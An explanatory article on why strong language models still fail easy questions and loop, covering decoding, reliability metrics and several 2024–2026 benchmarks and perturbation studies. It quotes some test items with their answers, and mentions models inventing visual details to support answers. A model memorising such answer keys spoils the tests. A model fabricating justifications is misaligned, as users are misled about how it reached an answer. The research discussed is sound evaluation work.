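# Why language models that write large programs still loop and fail simple problems

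## How language models produce answers, and what counts as failing a simple problem

A large language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous body of writing, that takes a passage of text and produces the words that come next. Those words may form an answer to a question, a mathematical proof or the code of an application. As of late 2026, the strongest models solve research problems that had been open for decades. They also sometimes fail questions that most people get right at a glance, and some get stuck repeating a sentence or an action until a time or cost limit stops them.

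Two events in November 2026 show how much these results differ. On the 23rd, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point of a network. Their algorithm makes no random choices and runs in linear time, so a network twice as large takes about twice as much work. Researchers already had a linear-time method that used randomness and a method without randomness that was extremely close to linear, but for decades no method had both properties. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that their main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked the argument and then simplified it.

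The next day Google DeepMind published a test of elementary questions, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, with every attempt correct on just over 92 percent of the groups of related questions. Astra, the model behind the spanning tree algorithm, therefore made at least one mistake on about one group in thirteen.

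### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. A large model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Software first splits the user's text into tokens and replaces each with a number, which makes some tasks different for the model than for a person. To count the letters in a word, for example, the model has to work from one or two numbers that stand for the whole word, whereas a person can look at the letters.

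Training automatically adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. When the model answers a question, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A separate rule picks one token. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a limit. The program never goes back to correct an earlier token. A model can write that it made a mistake, but the mistake stays in the text and keeps influencing what follows.

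Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens: "four", "three" and "five". The text so far describes seven mugs, three of them steaming, and ends with "the number without steam is". The model assigns the three tokens probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it gives "four" every time. The alternative is to draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The lower the temperature, the more often the program draws the most probable token.

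| Token | Greedy (T = 0) | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four | 100% | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| three | 0% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| five | 0% | 2% | 10% | 19% |

Greedy decoding and low temperatures make answers more uniform, which helps only if the model's most probable answer is correct. If the first two probabilities were swapped, so that "three" had 60 percent and the correct "four" only 30, greedy decoding would return the wrong answer every time, whereas sampling at temperature 1 would return the right one in about three attempts out of ten.

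### Written working, memory and tools

Producing one token takes a roughly fixed amount of computation, however hard the question is. A model that has to answer immediately must therefore do all its work in that first step. It can do more if it first writes a chain of thought, the intermediate working for the answer. In the mug example, it might list the mugs one by one and note whether each has steam. Each line adds computation, and the text holds the partial results.

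A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Many such models have an "effort" setting that controls how much reasoning they write; Khanna, Putterman and Song ran GPT-6.2 Astra on its Ultra and Max settings. More effort helps on some problems more than others. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual questions. With effort set to none, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 2 of the 85, the same number as when the experimenters removed the pictures. At its highest setting it solved 9, or 10.6 percent, the best score of the six. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 percent. The three people who took the test averaged 96.1 percent. GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so these scores may well understate what the newest models can do, but they show that a long chain of thought can leave most of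 the gap between a model and people.

The user's question, any instructions, and whatever the model has written so far must all fit in the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. Anything outside the window can affect the next token only through what the model learned in training.

An agent is a language model run repeatedly by a program that lets it call tools and see the results. The model writes a request, such as opening a file or running a test. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. Models write programs of many thousands of lines over many such rounds, reading error messages along the way.

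A long job eventually produces more history than the context window can hold. Many agent programs then use context compression, which replaces the earlier history with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes something similar in a model playing unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of 6.2, selected which strategy notes to carry forward and wrote them in its own dense shorthand, putting the level, a rotation index and the lengths of the mechanisms on one line. Good notes like these save a lot of space, but if a summary leaves out a failed attempt, nothing in the agent's input will discourage it from trying the same thing again.

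### One success in several, or success every time

Because most systems choose tokens with some randomness, the same question can get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. Researchers therefore ask a question several times and report one of three measures. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent, each starting afresh with no record of the others. Then:

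- pass@1 = p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed

One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The second formula subtracts this from 1 to get the probability that at least one attempt succeeds.

If a model answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, its pass@4 (the chance that at least one of four independent attempts is correct) is 99.99 percent, and its pass^4 (the chance that all four are correct) is 65.6 percent. Its pass@10 is practically 100 percent, while its pass^10 is about 35 percent. For any success rate between 0 and 100 percent, pass@k approaches 100 percent and pass^k approaches zero as the number of attempts increases.

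In a real test, the experimenter doesn't know p and has to estimate from n attempts, c of them correct. The usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all sets of k attempts that contain no error. If nine of ten attempts succeed, 126 of the 210 sets of four contain no error, so the estimate of pass^4 is 60 percent. Every set of four contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100 percent.

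The gap between the two measures shows a difference that an average score hides. Suppose two models both score 90 percent on pass@1 over a hundred questions. The first has a 90 percent chance of solving each question, while the second always solves ninety and never solves the other ten. The first scores 99.99 percent on pass@4 and 65.6 percent on pass^4, and the second scores 90 percent on both. The first model can solve every question but does so unreliably, whereas the second can't solve ten of them no matter how many times it retries. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, makes a similar distinction between models that fail a task decisively and models whose performance looks adequate but is unstable.

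This arithmetic also partly explains why a model can prove theorems yet fail a question about a coffee mug. A proof has to come out right only once. If a model makes ten attempts and nine are nonsense, a mathematician can discard the nine, and so can a proof checker such as Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Aaronson notes that the two proofs of another long-standing conjecture that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November came with Lean versions. Somebody who asks a chatbot an everyday question has no such filter and normally takes the first answer. But this explains only the unstable failures. Where p is zero or close to it, as it may be for some of the visual questions that GPT-5.5 kept missing, the failure must have another cause.

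### What "simple" means, and two ways to fail

A simple problem, in this field, is one that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues ask for questions that need only common sense or perception and no expertise. Problems that are easy for people may not be easy for programs. A pocket calculator instantly multiplies two ten-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do in their head, but that is no reason to think it could count mugs. How easy people find a problem also has to be measured. The human score in *An Exam for Active Observers* rests on three participants, which is enough to show that the questions are solvable but is weak evidence of what most people would find easy.

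The usual word for being strong on some hard tasks but weak on some easy ones is "jagged". It goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported an experiment with consultants. A VentureBeat news article, *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, credits the word to Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote that paper. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) still calls the frontier jagged and counts reliability over long tasks among the remaining human advantages.

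Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, illustrates the term with two results. Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was correct only 50.1 percent of the time. These results may come from different models, so they are better evidence of unevenness across the field than within one system. GPT-6.2 Astra's record is more telling because it shows both strength and weakness in a single model.

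Failures on simple problems are of two kinds, missed inferences and loops. A missed inference produces a short, wrong answer that is often fluent. In an example from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a user wants to have a car washed at a place 50 metres from home and asks whether to walk or drive. Gemini and DeepSeek both recommended walking and gave numbered reasons. Each reason may be sensible, but the user has to drive because the car needs to be at the car wash. A user who did not already know the answer would have little reason to doubt such a reply from its style.

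A loop is long output without progress, and it comes in two forms. In a text loop, a model repeats a stretch of output within one answer. For example, a reasoning model might write that it should check a count again, check it, and then write the same sentence again. In an action loop, an agent repeats a tool call that returns nothing new, such as reopening an unchanged file whose contents are still in its context window. Rerunning a test after editing the code is not a loop, since the result could be different.

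Song and colleagues define a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. This definition suits missed inferences but fits loops poorly, because a loop can consist entirely of true and relevant sentences that have stopped adding anything. Both kinds of failure can also occur in one run. An agent that misses the fact that a file is read-only may try to save it, get an error, and try again until its budget is gone. A test that marks only final answers would record this the same way as a wrong count of mugs, and telling the two apart would require the full log of the run.

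## Tests that ask elementary questions repeatedly

Google DeepMind designed Humanity's First Exam to catch intermittent failures. Kelly and colleagues limited it to single questions with single answers so that the scores would depend on the model and not on tools or the program around it. It therefore measures missed inferences but cannot show whether an agent gets stuck in an action loop.

The team started from popular posts on X and Reddit that showed newly released models making elementary mistakes. The posts fell into five areas: logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, keeping to constraints, and questions with a false premise. A trial with 500 prompts showed that these areas were too broad, because one prompt often needed several skills at once, so the team split them into 23 narrow abilities and wrote new questions for each. The final test covers 20 of the 23, but unevenly.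 Constraint satisfaction, which means obeying a format or prohibition that goes against how a model would normally answer, has 52 prompts, basic arithmetic has 12, and analogies have none.

Humanity's First Exam, from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One published question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. The team has released 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't train on the answers. It ran 18 models six times on each prompt, without web search, code or standing instructions.

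### Sixteen right answers

The main score has the name family pass^4. To pass a family, as Faisal explains the rule, a model must answer each of the four prompts correctly in four attempts out of four, which makes sixteen right answers. If p₁ to p₄ are the model's chances of success on the four prompts, its chance of passing is

family pass^4 = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^4

and the score for the whole test is the average over the 136 families.

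The six attempts per prompt give only an estimate of those chances. Six attempts contain 15 different sets of four, and one wrong answer leaves only 5 of those sets free of error. Under the usual estimate, one wrong answer among a family's 24 therefore cuts its credit from 100 percent to 33 percent. The published scores are consistent with partial credit of this kind, since 92.4 percent of 136 families is 125.7, which is not a whole number.

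The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100 percent on family pass@4, which requires only one success. On the stricter family pass^4 they averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 92.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 percent.

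That last figure is low partly because the rule is strict. A model with a 90 percent chance of answering each prompt correctly would score only 18.5 percent, because 0.9^16 is 0.185. In the main comparison by Kelly and colleagues, all twelve models, including the weakest, scored at least 98.5 percent on family pass@4. Nearly all the failures on this test are therefore of the unstable kind.

How unstable depends on how the errors spread. Take a model that is right 97 percent of the time on single attempts, roughly the level of the top five. Its family score could be almost anything from 61 to 97 percent:

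| Where the 3 percent of errors fall | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| Evenly and independently over all attempts (0.97^16) | 61% |
| On 3 percent of prompts, which always fail, scattered at random over the families (0.97^4) | 88.5% |
| On 3 percent of families, which always fail | 97% |
| Actual average of the top five | 85.8% |

The actual average is far above the figure expected if errors were independent, so the errors cluster on particular questions. The clustering is not complete, because the top five solved every family at least once. Astra's errors cluster strongly. It got 2.2 percent of its answers wrong, all in a group of families that makes up at least 7.6 percent of the test, so at most about 29 percent of its answers in that group were wrong. It answered every other family correctly all 24 times.

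A user would like to know which sort of question is coming up, but can't learn that from an average over the test. The averages are also less precise than their decimals suggest. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the team calculated its margins of error by resampling whole families ten thousand times. This is sensible because four variations on one idea are not independent evidence. With only 136 families, a rough calculation puts the margin for Astra at four or five points either way.

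### How the choice of questions shapes the score

Kelly and colleagues selected their questions rather than sampling easy ones at random. In May and June 2026 they tried each candidate seed question four times on each of five models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept a question only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong. It also had to be simple to explain, solvable with common sense or perception, and shocking, meaning that a leading model's failure would look absurd. In total, 321 seed questions met every condition, and the final test uses fewer than half of them.

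Requiring at least one error in twenty tries is a loose filter, but it still tilts the sample considerably toward questions the models sometimes miss. A question that all five models always answer correctly is excluded. One they answer correctly 99 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of being included, and one they answer correctly 90 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance.

So the failure rate on the exam differs from the failure rate on easy questions in general. Rojas writes that the best model still fails roughly one in thirteen easy questions on repeated tries. This is wrong for two reasons. The figure counts families of questions, each of which requires sixteen right answers, and the families descend from questions that some model had already failed. Estimating the failure rate on easy questions in general would require knowing how many candidate questions the five models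 answered perfectly. If, for illustration, they answered nine out of ten perfectly, and Astra would have answered all of those correctly too, its error rate on a single attempt would drop from 2.2 percent to 0.22 percent.

The selection of questions may also have affected the ranking. The panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so a weakness found only in OpenAI's models had four chances to get a question selected, while one found only in Anthropic's had eight. OpenAI's models then took the top two places. This bias is probably too small to explain Astra's lead of almost nineteen points over Claude Fable 5.2, but it makes small differences between companies hard to interpret.

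The exam still serves its main purpose, because a test full of questions that every model always answers correctly couldn't distinguish a dependable model from a slightly less dependable one. But scores from successive versions will be hard to compare. Google is running a public competition until 15 December, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and it expects the winning entries to shape later editions. If scores then fall, the most likely reason will be the new questions.

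Four people also tried each seed question, and the final set includes only questions that at least three of them answered correctly. Faisal puts their average at 90.8 percent on a single attempt, lower than Astra's 97.8, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same prompts. If the human average refers to the final seeds, more than a third of them had one wrong answer out of four. Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that "a majority of humans can complete", which is more modest than most of the news coverage.

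Humanity's First Exam has no human score for sixteen answers in a row. People would not reach 100 percent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) put everyday questions to people twice, including fill-in-the-blank items about soup on a stove or on a table. Participants' accuracy the first time correlated moderately (0.60) with their accuracy the second time. By the paper's estimate, an error on the second showing was 3.84 times as likely if there had been an error on the first. So people's mistakes on easy questions also cluster on particular items. Models may be less consistent than people on elementary questions, but the exam doesn't test this.

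### Pictures and text

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of all wrong answers to errors in visual perception. According to Rojas, misjudging a position, direction or path in the image accounted for 31 percent of wrong answers, the largest group, and miscounting objects accounted for another 23 percent.

Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, so picture prompts would produce 58 percent of the errors even if models erred equally often with and without pictures. The actual share, 73 percent, means that a picture prompt was about twice as likely to go wrong as a text prompt, or somewhat more if a few of the errors on picture prompts had other causes.

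The larger difference between the two kinds of prompt is that extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbolic ones. This may be because of how models take in images. In most current designs, software cuts the picture into small patches, and a part of the model called the encoder converts them into lists of numbers, which enter the context window alongside the text. The model can refer back to these numbers throughout its chain of thought, but it can't restore a detail that the encoder failed to capture. If the numbers don't separate a wisp of steam from the pale wall behind it, further reasoning about the mugs starts from wrong information. With a text puzzle, the model has the whole question, and writing out the steps supplies the missing reasoning.

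### Seeing what a picture implies

A month before DeepMind's exam, the data company Scale AI and the AI company Elorian released a visual test on which models do much worse. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about 288 images and 234 silent video clips, and the answers are never directly visible. One question asks whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another asks why a person in a clip stops chasing a bus. A third shows a row of beakers with one label hidden, which the viewer has to work out from the pattern of the others.

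Twenty people answered 93.1 percent of the questions correctly. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, answered 53.6 percent correctly, and most of the others scored below 40 percent. Without the pictures, Astra's score fell to 6.6 percent, so the questions do depend on seeing them.

The selection here worked differently from DeepMind's. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of review cut them to 522, or 15 percent. Reviewers removed questions that a close-up would settle, questions that needed special knowledge, and any they did not unanimously agree on. None of these criteria requires a model to fail, so the low model scores are better evidence of a general weakness than the scores on Humanity's First Exam. However, the procedure raises the human score, because reviewers were most likely to remove questions that people disagree on.

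People still did better than the models even when they felt unsure. They marked 63 of the 522 answers as uncertain and got 85.7 percent of those right.

Social questions were the hardest for the models, which averaged 24.4 percent on them against 34.1 percent in the other three domains. Their answers are also the most open to interpretation. Guo and colleagues caution that unanimous agreement within a narrow group of annotators doesn't establish a universal reading of someone's face or motives, and they treat these scores as measuring agreement with the annotators. That objection applies much less to physical and spatial questions, where the gap between people and Astra is just as wide, at 94.9 percent to 53.6 percent.

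More reasoning raised scores overall, but not on every type of question. On questions about what must have happened before the picture, Astra scored 64 percent at the high effort setting, 50 percent at the next one up and 56 percent at the maximum. That drop is weak evidence, because the eleven types of question average about 47 items each, so 14 points is about seven questions. Astra's flat score on whether a person or object could reach a certain place is more interesting. It scored 22 percent at both medium and maximum effort, while Claude Opus 5.5, which was nine points behind Astra overall, scored 59 percent at its highest tested setting. Performance can therefore be uneven within a single skill, as well as between skills as different as theorem proving and counting mugs.

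These numbers will soon be out of date. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2 percent, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 46.6 percent. The 6.2 models that lead DeepMind's exam came out too late to be included in the comparison.

### Why models misread pictures

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. They attributed 53 percent to perception, such as mistaking an object or the direction it faces, 41 percent to a failure to infer something the picture only implies, and 5 percent to faulty logic applied to facts the model had got right. These labels describe mistakes as they appear in the answers, so they can't establish what went on inside the model, and it is hard to distinguish missing a clue from failing to grasp its importance. Still, the small share for logic is consistent with the modest benefit from extra reasoning.

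Models also struggle to read clocks. In 2025 Alek Safar published ClockBench, a set of 180 drawn clock faces with four questions about each. People read the time correctly on 89.1 percent of the clocks, and the best of eleven models did so on 13.3 percent. The other questions asked the model to add hours and minutes, turn a hand or change the time zone. Models that had read the clock correctly could usually answer these, so the difficulty was in reading the dial. Stanford HAI later reported a figure of 50.1 percent, which would be a steep rise in well under a year if the two figures are comparable.

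A second, closer look improves models' scores, as expected if they lose details when they first take in an image or video. Guo and colleagues let four models work on 388 of their questions as agents that could crop and enlarge the image or pull more frames from a video. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8 to 51.3 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 41.2 to 57.7 percent. GPT-6 Astra started higher and improved less, but finished first with 59.3 percent. More frames helped even without tools. On the video questions, Astra gained 17.9 points when the limit rose from 10 frames to 500.

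The closer look reduced only some kinds of error. Across the four models, missed clues fell from 154 to 110 and misidentified objects or people from 181 to 147. Errors about depth, in which the model takes two things that overlap in the flat image to be lined up in space, went from 102 to 101. Guo and colleagues explain that enlarging a flat image can't restore the depth it has lost. That is true but incomplete, because the people who took the test saw the same flat images and judged depth well enough to score almost 95 percent. They know from a lifetime of moving around how large cars are and how things look from the side. The models either lack that knowledge or fail to apply it to the picture, and the experiment doesn't show which.

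Another explanation, which some evidence supports, is that models fill in from language what they haven't taken from the image. When Astra answered without pictures, its few successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and invented details to support it. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, asked models to explain how they had reached their answers, and a few of the replies contained made-up visual facts. Because only a few did, invention looks like a contributing cause at most. It is also hard to detect, because a model may write an explanation to fit an answer it reached in some other way.

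Different models share the causes of these failures, whatever they are. On questions that five or more models failed, typically 80 percent of the failing models made the same kind of mistake. Independent errors would not agree that often. A second model from another company is therefore a weaker check on a picture question than it seems, because both may well give the same wrong answer.

### What "a child can do it" rests on

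Reports on these tests often say that a child could answer the questions, as Rojas does of Humanity's First Exam. For most of the tests, nobody has checked whether this is true.

DeepMind's human evidence comes from four raters per seed question, and neither the paper's summary nor the press coverage says that any of them were children. Guo and colleagues aimed their questions at "any attentive adult" and tested them on twenty annotators. *StateSight* tested thirty adults on 60 items, and describes them as a convenience sample that can show whether the items make sense but not how well the population would do. It also counts an item as easy for people only if at least 80 percent of the participants solved it, and some of its items fell below 70. Labelling each item this way is more informative than reporting one human average, because a test with a high average can still include questions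 that a third of adults get wrong.

BabyVision is the exception. Liang Chen and colleagues released it in January 2026 with 388 visual tasks that need almost no language, such as finding the odd one out, tracing a line through a tangle or matching a shape to its shadow. Adults averaged 94.1 percent, while the best model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 percent. The team also gave a 20-task version to children aged three to twelve. Most of the leading models scored below the three-year-olds. Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat the three-year-olds but scored about twenty points below the six-year-olds.

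The phrase is based on one direct comparison with children, which covered twenty tasks and used models that several newer generations have since replaced. The comparison supports the claim that in early 2026 small children beat the best models at some purely visual tasks. It doesn't apply to reading neon signs, which a three-year-old can't do, or to judging who holds authority in a room.

| Test | Who took it | Human score | Best model when published |
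|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam | Four raters per seed question | 90.8% | 97.8% (single attempt) |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Twenty annotators | 93.1% | 53.6% |
| BabyVision | Adults; children on 20 tasks | 94.1% (adults) | 49.7% |
| SimpleBench | Nine adults | 83.7% | 41.7% |

SimpleBench, the last row, is the oldest of the four and the only one without pictures. Its makers, who go by Philip and Hemang, published it in 2024 with about two hundred multiple-choice questions on space, time, social understanding and trick wording. The human average of 83.7 percent comes from only nine people, none with special training, and the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7 percent. Guo and colleagues still cite SimpleBench as showing that leading models lag significantly behind people. That was clearly true in 2024, but by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4 percent, within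 eight points of the human average, and models have improved a great deal since.

A typical question from the set describes someone dropping ice cubes into a hot frying pan, a few more each minute, and gives enough figures to work out an average. The model has to say how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end. The answer is none, because the ice has melted. Models used to do the arithmetic anyway, although the figures are there only to make the question look like a familiar arithmetic exercise.

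## Experiments that reword or simplify a known puzzle

Models may fail the frying-pan question because they mistake it for a familiar exercise, or because they would fail any question about melting ice. To distinguish these explanations, researchers compare models' accuracy on different versions of a problem. They either change the names and numbers while keeping the structure and difficulty the same, or edit a famous puzzle to make it easy.

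A solver who understands a problem should do about equally well on reworded versions of it, and at least as well on easier ones. If a model's accuracy varies widely between versions, a likely cause is that its answers depend on how closely the wording matches its training text, which has no bearing on the solution. But new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder, or an edit may make the question ambiguous. The model may treat the edit as a typo and answer the original puzzle. If the experimenters ask each version only a few times, the variation may be due to chance.

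### Alice's brothers and sisters

In the "Alice in Wonderland" problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. For example, if Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, her brother has 7 sisters. The number of brothers doesn't matter, but it is easy to forget Alice and answer M.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave models four versions that differed only in these numbers. They collected at least 30 answers for each combination of model, version and style of instruction. Most models answered fewer than 40 percent correctly, and many never did. The best averages were 59 percent for GPT-4o, 51 for Claude 3 Opus and 48 for GPT-4, but these models' accuracy varied widely between versions. Over 60 attempts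 at each version, GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. With that many attempts, chance might explain a difference of 15 or 20 points, but not one this large.

Three control questions about the same family ruled out several simpler explanations. The questions were how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M) and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models that failed the original did well on all three, and the swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original and needs the same sum. The models could evidently read the numbers, count Alice as a girl and add one, but they couldn't dependably consider the family from the brother's point of view.

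The experiment showed that the skill was fragile, but gave less evidence about why. Nobody outside the companies that trained the models could check which versions of the puzzle resembled something in the training data. Researchers avoid this problem when they train small models from scratch, as they did with a model for the 15-puzzle.

Nezhurina and colleagues looked for signs of leakage, meaning that test questions had got into the training data. They published the Alice problem in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the next month, solved it almost every time. It then did badly on a closely related problem, featuring both Alice and Bob, that they had not yet published. To see whether leakage could produce this pattern, they trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100 percent on most versions of the original,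 but it still did poorly on the related problem. This shows that leakage could explain Claude's result but doesn't prove that it does, and a month is very little time for a new puzzle to get into a model's training data.

Reasoning models did much better. To reduce the risk of leakage, Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on less exposed versions of the puzzle, one of which replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. DeepSeek-R1 answered 59 percent of the friends questions correctly, but its scores varied widely between versions. Across the friends version and two harder ones, the largest ordinary models stayed well below 20 percent, while OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70 percent and varied little. Leakage could have helped OpenAI's models, since their training data is secret. It's a less likely explanation for the 70 percent score of s1.1-32B, an open model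 made by training an ordinary model on a small set of worked solutions unrelated to Alice.

But writing out long reasoning is not enough by itself. One model of the same size, trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, scored 94 percent on a set of competition math problems but 0.3 percent on the friends version of the puzzle.

### Famous puzzles with the difficulty taken out

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, collected 97 well-known logic puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious. They call the altered versions "unpuzzles".

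One of the original puzzles concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to determine whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the other two counts must both reach zero. That can happen only if those two counts start out equal or a multiple of three apart, and the differences between the starting counts are 2, 2 and 4.

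The unpuzzle increases the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15. Each purple chameleon can then meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings they are all maroon, so no theory is needed to solve it.

OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it did so by reusing the argument for the original puzzle. It found that the obstacle in that argument was gone and concluded that all the chameleons could turn maroon, without describing any meetings that would make this happen. The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else could still prevent it. Graders marked only the final answer, so the accuracy scores probably understate how often the famous version shaped a model's reasoning.

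All ten models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 79 to 18 percent and o1's from 87 to 60. OpenAI's o3 had the smallest drop, from 88 to 74. Four annotators read o1's solutions and found material carried over from the original puzzle in 38 of the 97. In 22 of those 38, o1 reached a wrong answer by reproducing the old solution almost exactly.

To test whether the models simply couldn't do the easy reasoning, the team took 64 unpuzzles and gave each a new story with the same logic. In place of chameleons, there are 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and any two fans of different clubs who meet both switch to the third club. These are the percentages correct for five of the nine models on this subset:

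| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Same logic, new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better with the new story. o1 solved only about six more puzzles, which could be luck, but it is unlikely that all nine models improved by chance. Malek and colleagues conclude that the models failed at least partly because they had memorised the original puzzles, and the comparison supports this.

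GPT-4o lost 25 points when the puzzle became trivial and regained 19 of them with the new story, so resemblance to the famous text may account for most of its loss. But o1 lost 27 points and regained only 9, so either it still matched the new stories to the originals, or something else made these easy questions hard. o3 lost no points on this subset, although it did on the full set of 97.

### How far names and numbers matter

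The best-known experiment of this type is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues. It took 100 school arithmetic problems from a standard test and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Accuracy fell across 25 models, and many people have since cited the result as proof that language models don't reason.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models whose weights are public. Like the DeepMind team, they resampled whole families of related questions to judge what chance could explain. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new variants also contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals, and once the analysis accounted for this, 4 of the 8 effects were no longer significant. *GSM-Symbolic* had called number size an unlikely explanation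 for the drop on its harder variants, but it didn't check arithmetic on every combination of numbers. Długosz and colleagues tested only models from the original study, so their result corrects the earlier findings about those models but doesn't show how today's best systems perform.

*EngiBench* (2025), a test of engineering problems, also found a small effect. Minor changes of wording or numbers lowered average accuracy from 82.9 to 81.5 percent. Nezhurina and colleagues note that *GSM-Symbolic* gives no conclusive evidence that strong models such as GPT-4o break down. Changing the numbers in an ordinary exercise therefore usually lowers accuracy only slightly, and the huge swings on the Alice problem are an exception that still needs explaining.

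Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant statements to some of their problems, which lowered accuracy further. These drops are hard to interpret because people rarely mention a detail for no reason. If a question about the cost of ten pens adds that the shop gives a discount to regular customers, a solver who applies the discount may have misjudged what the questioner meant without making an error of logic.

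### Misreading the question, or guessing what the user meant

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two possibilities. Their test, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly from children's puzzle collections. Each pair consists of a problem and a slightly edited version that needs a different method and has a different answer. In one pair, two cars leave cities 300 km apart at 60 and 70 km/h. In the original, they drive towards each other and meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2 hours 18 minutes. In the edited version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

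Both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 86 percent on the original puzzles, but o1 scored 30 percent on the edited versions and DeepSeek-R1 scored 23 percent. Part of the gap arises because the team chose originals that leading models could already solve, but that choice alone would not produce a gap of nearly 60 points.

The team then told the models that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow its literal meaning. This should have stopped any model that was silently correcting a supposed typing error. Scores on the edited problems rose by about 5 points on average, with o1 gaining 11 and DeepSeek-R1 only 4. Guessing at the user's intention therefore explains only a minority of the failures.

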